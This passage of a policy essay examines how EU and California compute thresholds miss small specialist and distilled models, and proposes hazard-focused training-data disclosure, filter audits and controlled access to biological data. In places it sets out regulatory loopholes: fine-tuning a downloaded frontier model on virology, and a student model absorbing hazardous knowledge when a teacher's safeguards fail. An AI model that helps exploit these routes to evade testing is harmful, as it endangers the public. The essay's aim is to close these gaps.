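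As evidence, Cohere notes that Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute. Falcon is about 22 times larger but used only about five times the compute, because it trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama model trained on about 15 trillion. Both used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so they would have been on the same side of the EU and California thresholds. Still, the example shows that a newer model can do more with less compute, which is a serious problem for a threshold that stays the same for years.

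The Institute for Law & AI article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in late 2026 would perform about as well as one trained with 1.6 × 10²⁶ in late 2023. A developer could now stay within the EU threshold and match a model that would have been well over it when lawmakers chose the number.

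This seems to be a reason to lower the thresholds, yet much of the pressure in Europe and the United States is to avoid covering too many developers. The disagreement is partly about which of two aims a threshold should serve, since a single threshold can't serve both for long. Heim and Koessler interpret the AI Act as covering models at or above the current frontier, so its threshold should rise as the largest models grow. That makes sense if the aim is to examine the newest and least understood models. If the aim is to find any model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because a dangerous model doesn't become harmless when a better one appears.

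Compute thresholds also barely account for gains from post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while usually adding only about 1% to total compute. The EU and California both count post-training compute, but an extra 1% will rarely push a model over a threshold.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected post-training to improve models gradually, without letting them skip several generations of scaling. That was reasonable for general ability but is less reliable for a single field. For example, ether0, a small chemistry model, beat frontier models at designing molecules.

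### Four models

The table applies the EU and California thresholds to four models. The large model has a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The specialist is the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model that Doll and colleagues adapted to German medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. The student has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion ordinary tokens, then on 100 billion more written by the large model.

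| Model | Total compute (FLOP) | Above the thresholds? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Both | None |
| The same model trained on filtered data | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Both | Possibly an unnecessary biology test |
| Small specialist | At most 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Neither | A missed danger, if the field is hazardous |
| Small student of the large model | 9 × 10²³ | Neither | A missed danger, if the lessons are hazardous |

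**The large general model** is the case lawmakers had in mind. Its general ability makes it likely to have several dangerous skills, and crossing the threshold triggers testing. If it turns out to be harmless, the only loss is a round of unnecessary tests and some paperwork. However, the same model would fall below California's threshold if the developer trained it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. That would lower the compute to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and probably make little difference to what the model could do.

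A regulator who sees only training compute cannot tell a model trained on filtered data from an unfiltered one. If the developer has successfully removed text about biological weapons, the biology tests may be unnecessary. But removing that text does little to stop a model from attacking software, and a filter that worked on a small model may fail on one with a trillion parameters, so it is reasonable to test the model anyway. The main drawback is that filtering doesn't reduce the developer's duties until the tests are complete. A developer who added extra virology text instead would face the same initial duties, so the tests have to be good enough to tell the two models apart.

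Missing the small specialist is a more serious failure. Its extra training took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which five A100 chips running at full speed could do in a week. Nobody could monitor every run of that size. The harm from missing such a model depends on its field and its users. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, regulators can't recall the copies.

California's law doesn't necessarily cover a developer who makes a specialist model from a larger one. Suppose a startup downloads the trillion-parameter model and trains it briefly on virology. The total compute is over 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model themselves. The startup has done neither, so it isn't a frontier developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose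 model normally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The German medical training used at most 0.5%.

The student would stay below both thresholds even if the law counted the compute its teacher used to generate the training data. The preamble to the AI Act counts synthetic data generation toward a model's total compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 100 billion tokens from a trillion-parameter teacher would add 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The teacher would have to generate about 4.5 trillion tokens to bring the student's total to 10²⁵. A rule that also counted the teacher's own training would cover the student, but it would also cover thousands of harmless small models that learned from larger ones.

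Distillation could also get around one of the main limits on small models. A small model trained on ordinary text learns few rare facts because each one appears too seldom for the model to devote capacity to it. A teacher model can write about those facts as often as the student needs. A student trained on general conversation wouldn't learn much about weapons this way, but one trained on thousands of detailed answers about a hazardous subject might. The teacher's safeguards may prevent it from writing those answers. If they fail, the student can retain the knowledge without the safeguards, and its developer may have no duty to test it. Missing a danger of this kind could be the most harmful of the four errors, because the student is cheap to run and easy to copy.

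### Possible amendments

**Lower thresholds for named kinds of data** would bring some specialists into the law while keeping the advantages of an early, countable measure. To avoid the problem with "primarily", lawmakers could count only the compute spent on the named data, whatever else the model trained on. For $D_h$ tokens of hazardous text and $N$ parameters, that would be

$$C_h \approx 6ND_h$$

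If 0.03% of the large general model's text were hazardous, $C_h$ would be 3.6 × 10²² FLOP. After perfect filtering, $C_h$ would be zero, so it would distinguish the first two models in the table, which total compute does not. A biological version of the small specialist would have a $C_h$ of about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A threshold low enough to include it would apply to training that costs about $630 at Heim and Koessler's prices, including many harmless academic projects.

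The measure also depends on identifying the hazardous text correctly. In the earlier example of a rare domain, a classifier that seemed good overstated the hazardous share by a factor of nearly 18, and $C_h$ would be wrong by the same factor. Lawmakers could avoid this error by using a broad category, such as all virology papers, but the measure would then mostly count harmless research. A lower threshold for named data therefore works best for large sequence models, because their data is easier to recognise and they have fewer developers.

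**Designation by capability** avoids counting compute or classifying text. The Commission can already designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with systemic risk, but Heim and Koessler find it unclear what "equivalent" means. In principle, designation could cover the student and a specialist that was still general-purpose. But the Commission would need evidence about a model that nobody had to test, and might learn of it only after release. Developers would also find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them. Designation is useful as a backstop when somebody has already noticed a dangerous model.

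A law that **combines compute thresholds with domain tests** would require an inexpensive screening test for models above a low threshold, and full testing for those that exceed a high threshold or do unexpectedly well on the screening test. Suppose 1,000 models a year cross the lower threshold, a screening test costs $10,000 and full testing costs $1 million. Fully testing every model would cost $1 billion, while screening them all and fully testing 5% would cost $60 million. If ten of the models were dangerous and the screening test caught 80% of them, two would be missed. A law with only one threshold would miss all ten if they fell below it.

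The Commission's 10²³ figure would be a convenient lower threshold, because many developers already have to know whether their models exceed it. The screening test could measure loss on the correct answers to biology questions held by a government body. It would also need to work for models that don't process text, for example by measuring loss on viral sequences. Developers would have to screen modified models too, however little compute the modification used. Otherwise, a hazardous equivalent of the German medical model would be tested only by its original developer, before it had learned the hazardous field.

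Combining compute with domain tests seems the best of these amendments for narrow dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't rely on compute to predict what a model has learned. It would cost more than the current laws, and small developers might need a public body to run the screening test for them. The test would also have to come before release, at least for models whose parameters anyone can download.

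## Disclosing what a model was trained on

Before a run begins, a developer can know both what is in the training data and how much compute the run will use. The composition of the data can distinguish models trained with the same amount of compute, such as the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on the same number of tokens.

The EU and California already require developers to disclose information about training data. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for copyright holders and consumers, and none requires developers to report what share of the data is hazardous.

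### The EU's public summary

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template. For text, providers tick one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They also describe the types of content, name the large public datasets, and describe private datasets, user data and synthetic data. For text collected by their own crawlers, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

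A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. The WMDP biology papers contain about 150 million tokens, so they would count as large only for a model trained on less than 5 billion tokens of public text. The domain list might show that a developer had crawled a virology journal, but not how much of it ended up in the training data. The Commission states in the notice that providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

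Providers don't have to report whether they filtered out weapons knowledge. The template has a section on removing illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. A bomb-making manual might count as illegal, but a published virology paper is legal, so the section doesn't cover its removal.

The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, and can demand corrections or impose a fine. But it won't check whether a provider used particular works. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

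The Commission lists several purposes for the summary. The first is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Another is to help researchers evaluate "potential risks and harms associated with the data used", but the template has no field for those risks.

### Documentation for the AI Office

The AI Office can get more information privately. Providers must keep technical documentation on each model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and helps providers show compliance, includes a form for this documentation. The form covers the model's design and size, the training process, energy use, and the type and origin of the data. Annex XI of the Act also requires information on how the provider selected and filtered the data. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

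Companies that build products on the model receive some of this information. The AI Office must request the information intended for it, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary. It must keep the answers confidential. Providers who sign the code also commit to supplying any additional information the office needs for its tasks.

The AI Office could therefore probably ask what share of a model's training data is hazardous, especially if the model poses systemic risk. But the form doesn't require the provider to have measured it. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?*, a commentary from Britain's Open Data Institute, warns that open text boxes in the documentation allow sparse answers, and proposes specific criteria and predefined domains instead. Those domains could include biological and chemical weapons.

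### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use to post a "high-level summary" of the training data on their website. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), the types of data, the collection dates and any use of synthetic data. Several other topics concern copyright and personal information.

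The most relevant topic is whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. A developer who removed text about weapons would arguably have to mention it, but wouldn't have to say how much was removed or how much was left.

AB 2013 covers some models that compute thresholds miss. Under the law, fine-tuning is a substantial modification if it materially changes what a system can do, so the developer of the small specialist model in the previous section would have to provide a summary of its training data if it released the model to Californians. The law may also cover models that generate DNA or protein sequences, since it defines generative AI as systems whose output resembles their training data.

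The law's stated goal is to help consumers compare AI systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The law contains no penalties, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects the Attorney General to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

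Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend it while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision ten days later, and developers still have to comply, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

| Rule | Most relevant information | Who sees it | Could a regulator learn the hazardous share? |
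|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Types of content and main domains crawled | Everyone | No |
| EU technical documentation | How the provider selected and filtered data | The AI Office on request, with some parts for companies building on the model | Only if it asks and the provider can measure the share |
| California's AB 2013 | Whether and why the developer processed the data | Everyone | No |

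### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety". It doesn't define safety or mention weapons. It mentions keyword rules and classifiers, but only for removing illegal content. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", but the summary doesn't show whether it did so for Astra.

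OpenAI also reports using specialised models to generate synthetic data in domains where training data is "comparatively scarce". It doesn't name the domains. They may all be harmless, but a regulator would want to know what they are, because a model can learn facts from synthetic text that are too rare in ordinary text for it to learn.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is no more informative. Its one sentence on removing illegal content lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". A year earlier, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had published their experiments on filtering out weapons knowledge, but the summary doesn't indicate whether the company used such a filter for Opus 5.

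These summaries are fairly typical. AIAL, a Dublin research group, reviewed the published summaries when enforcement began, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It graded most of them C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. The group found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. OpenAI's Astra summary, published a month later, also lists only kinds of website, such as research and patent repositories.

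The California disclosures can be even broader. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together and gives the size of their datasets as "trillions of tokens", so a reader can't use it to compare one OpenAI model with another.

O'Brien and colleagues disclosed far more about their research models. They published the share of documents each filter removed, the cut-offs, the filtering code and the models. They had no commercial product to protect, but their paper shows that a developer can report these details.

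### A disclosure about hazards

A more useful disclosure would start with the share of the training data that is hazardous. The regulator would define "hazardous" for each type of weapon and provide labelled examples. Developers should report the number of hazardous tokens as well as the percentage. If 0.03% of a 20-trillion-token corpus is hazardous, that is 6 billion tokens. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves 300 million, twice the size of the WMDP biology corpus. Those tokens are only 0.0015% of the training data, but a large model could still learn a lot from them.

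An auditor could check the figure by reading a random sample of the training text. If $n$ randomly chosen documents contain nothing hazardous, the auditor can be 95% confident that the share of hazardous documents is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Confirming a share below 0.01% would therefore require reading 30,000 documents. A keyword filter reduces the work. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, so an auditor with a similar list could read about 2,500 flagged documents instead. They would also need to sample the unflagged ones, since the list won't catch everything.

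The auditor also needs to know that the sample comes from the real training data. Before the run, the developer could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each block of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the block. The auditor would later choose blocks at random and check them against their hashes. This wouldn't reveal data that the developer never declared. Comparing the declared number of tokens with the compute used would expose a large omission, but it would probably miss 150 million undeclared tokens, which would add less than a thousandth of a percent to the compute. The auditor could also repeat a short stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and see whether the result closely matches the next saved checkpoint.

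Developers should also disclose **upsampling**, which means repeating some text more often than the rest. If document $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and appears $r_i$ times in training, the hazardous share of what the model trains on is

$$w_h = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} r_i n_i}{\sum_i r_i n_i}$$

where $H$ is the set of hazardous documents. Suppose 0.03% of the unique text is hazardous, and the developer uses it six times and everything else once. The hazardous share is then 0.18%. If all of those repetitions come in the last tenth of training, the share in that phase is 1.8%. Developers should therefore report the share for each phase, and count synthetic rewrites of hazardous documents as repetitions. To check, an auditor could choose a hundred known papers and search the full training record for copies and close paraphrases.

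For each data filter, the developer should report which hazards it covers, its rules and cut-offs, how much data it removed, and its error rates. The auditor could run the filter on a secret set of labelled documents, including translations, lectures and exam questions. With 400 hazardous documents, the auditor could measure a recall of 95% to within about two percentage points. A larger set of harmless documents would give the false-positive rate. The auditor should also rerun the filter on some of the original data to confirm that the developer used it.

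**Biological sequence data** needs its own entry, because a text filter won't recognise it. The developer should list the databases used, the number of sequences from each family of viruses, and any exclusions. In the experiment by Maiwald and colleagues, one family accounted for most of the damage from filtering, so a single figure for all viruses isn't enough. Sequences are easier to audit than text because software can find close matches to a reference list of controlled pathogens. The auditor could often check the whole dataset instead of a sample.

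### Controlling access to biological data

Disclosure lets a regulator see what data a developer used, but it doesn't stop anyone else from using the same data. If a developer leaves public viral data out of a sequence model, someone who downloads the model can still train it on that data. Restricting access to the most sensitive data would make that harder.

WMDP already restricts access to its corpus of biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers must register and apply to use it. A tiered system could do the same for new biological data. Most sequences would stay open, while researchers would have to register to use more sensitive collections. The highest tier might contain measurements of how particular changes make a virus more dangerous. Approved researchers could train models on those measurements on secure computers without being able to download them.

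The custodian of each dataset would know who had used it, and asking them would take much less work than searching every developer's training data. But a tiered system can't recall data that is already public, and researchers need to share sequences quickly during an outbreak. The system therefore works best for small collections of new measurements, where few copies exist and delays do less harm.

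### Objections

Developers treat the composition of their training data as a trade secret. In its lawsuit over AB 2013, California's training data transparency law, xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The judge who refused to suspend the law found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a safety group supporting California, compares the law to an ingredient label in its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) and points out that developers don't have to hand over datasets or source code.

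These replies are more convincing for current disclosures than for more detailed ones. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's case is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries, but those summaries are very general. A rival could learn something useful from exact upsampling rates or filter settings, but much less from the percentage of training text that is about biological weapons, which has little commercial value.

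Publishing too much could also help an attacker. A list of the most hazardous sources would show them what to read, and a good blocklist would give them search terms. An archive of every document a filter removed would be worse, because it would put the hazardous text in one place. Developers can avoid most of this risk by publishing statistics without naming sources. After an audit, they could delete the archive and keep only the documents' hashes.

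Classifier error is a more serious problem. Two developers with different classifiers could report very different figures for the same data. Requiring everyone to use the same classifier would make the figures more comparable, although its errors would still vary with the type of text. Developers should therefore report a range as well as a best estimate.

The hardest objection to answer is that the share of hazardous training data only weakly predicts capability, which also depends on the model's size and reasoning. Under the power law from the biography experiments, a developer who cut that share to a fourteenth and made the model ten times larger might end up with a model that had as much hazardous knowledge as before. A low share therefore shouldn't exempt a developer from testing, though a high share or a sharp rise from the previous model is a good reason to test sooner and more thoroughly.

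The cost is modest for a large developer. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their whole corpus in about a day and a half on 80 chips. Filtering 20 trillion tokens the same way would take about 105,000 chip-hours, or roughly $420,000 at $4 per chip-hour. Training a trillion-parameter model on that text would cost about $84 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Estimating the share from a random sample would cost even less than filtering all the text. The cost of expert reviewers would matter more to a small company.

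### Public or confidential?

Public disclosure lets independent researchers find omissions, as AIAL did, and lets customers compare developers. But developers have strong reasons to keep public statements vague. They can be more specific with a regulator that must protect their secrets, which can also ask follow-up questions. Outsiders then have to trust that the regulator is competent and willing to act. California's SB 53 compromises by letting developers remove trade secrets from the safety information they publish, as Sokhansanj notes.

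A hazard disclosure could be split in a similar way:

| Subject | Public | Regulator and auditor only |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous share | A broad range for each type of weapon | The estimate, its margin of error and the sampled documents |
| Upsampling | Whether the developer repeated hazardous text or generated more | The share in each phase and the number of repetitions |
| Filters | Which hazards they cover and their audited error rates | Keywords, cut-offs and test documents |
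| Sequence data | Whether the data includes controlled pathogens | Databases and counts by virus family |

The public column would reveal little that helps a competitor or an attacker, but it would give readers more information about weapons knowledge than the current summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The EU could introduce the confidential part first, because the AI Office can already request information and has to protect it. California would need a new law, since AB 2013 covers only public disclosure.
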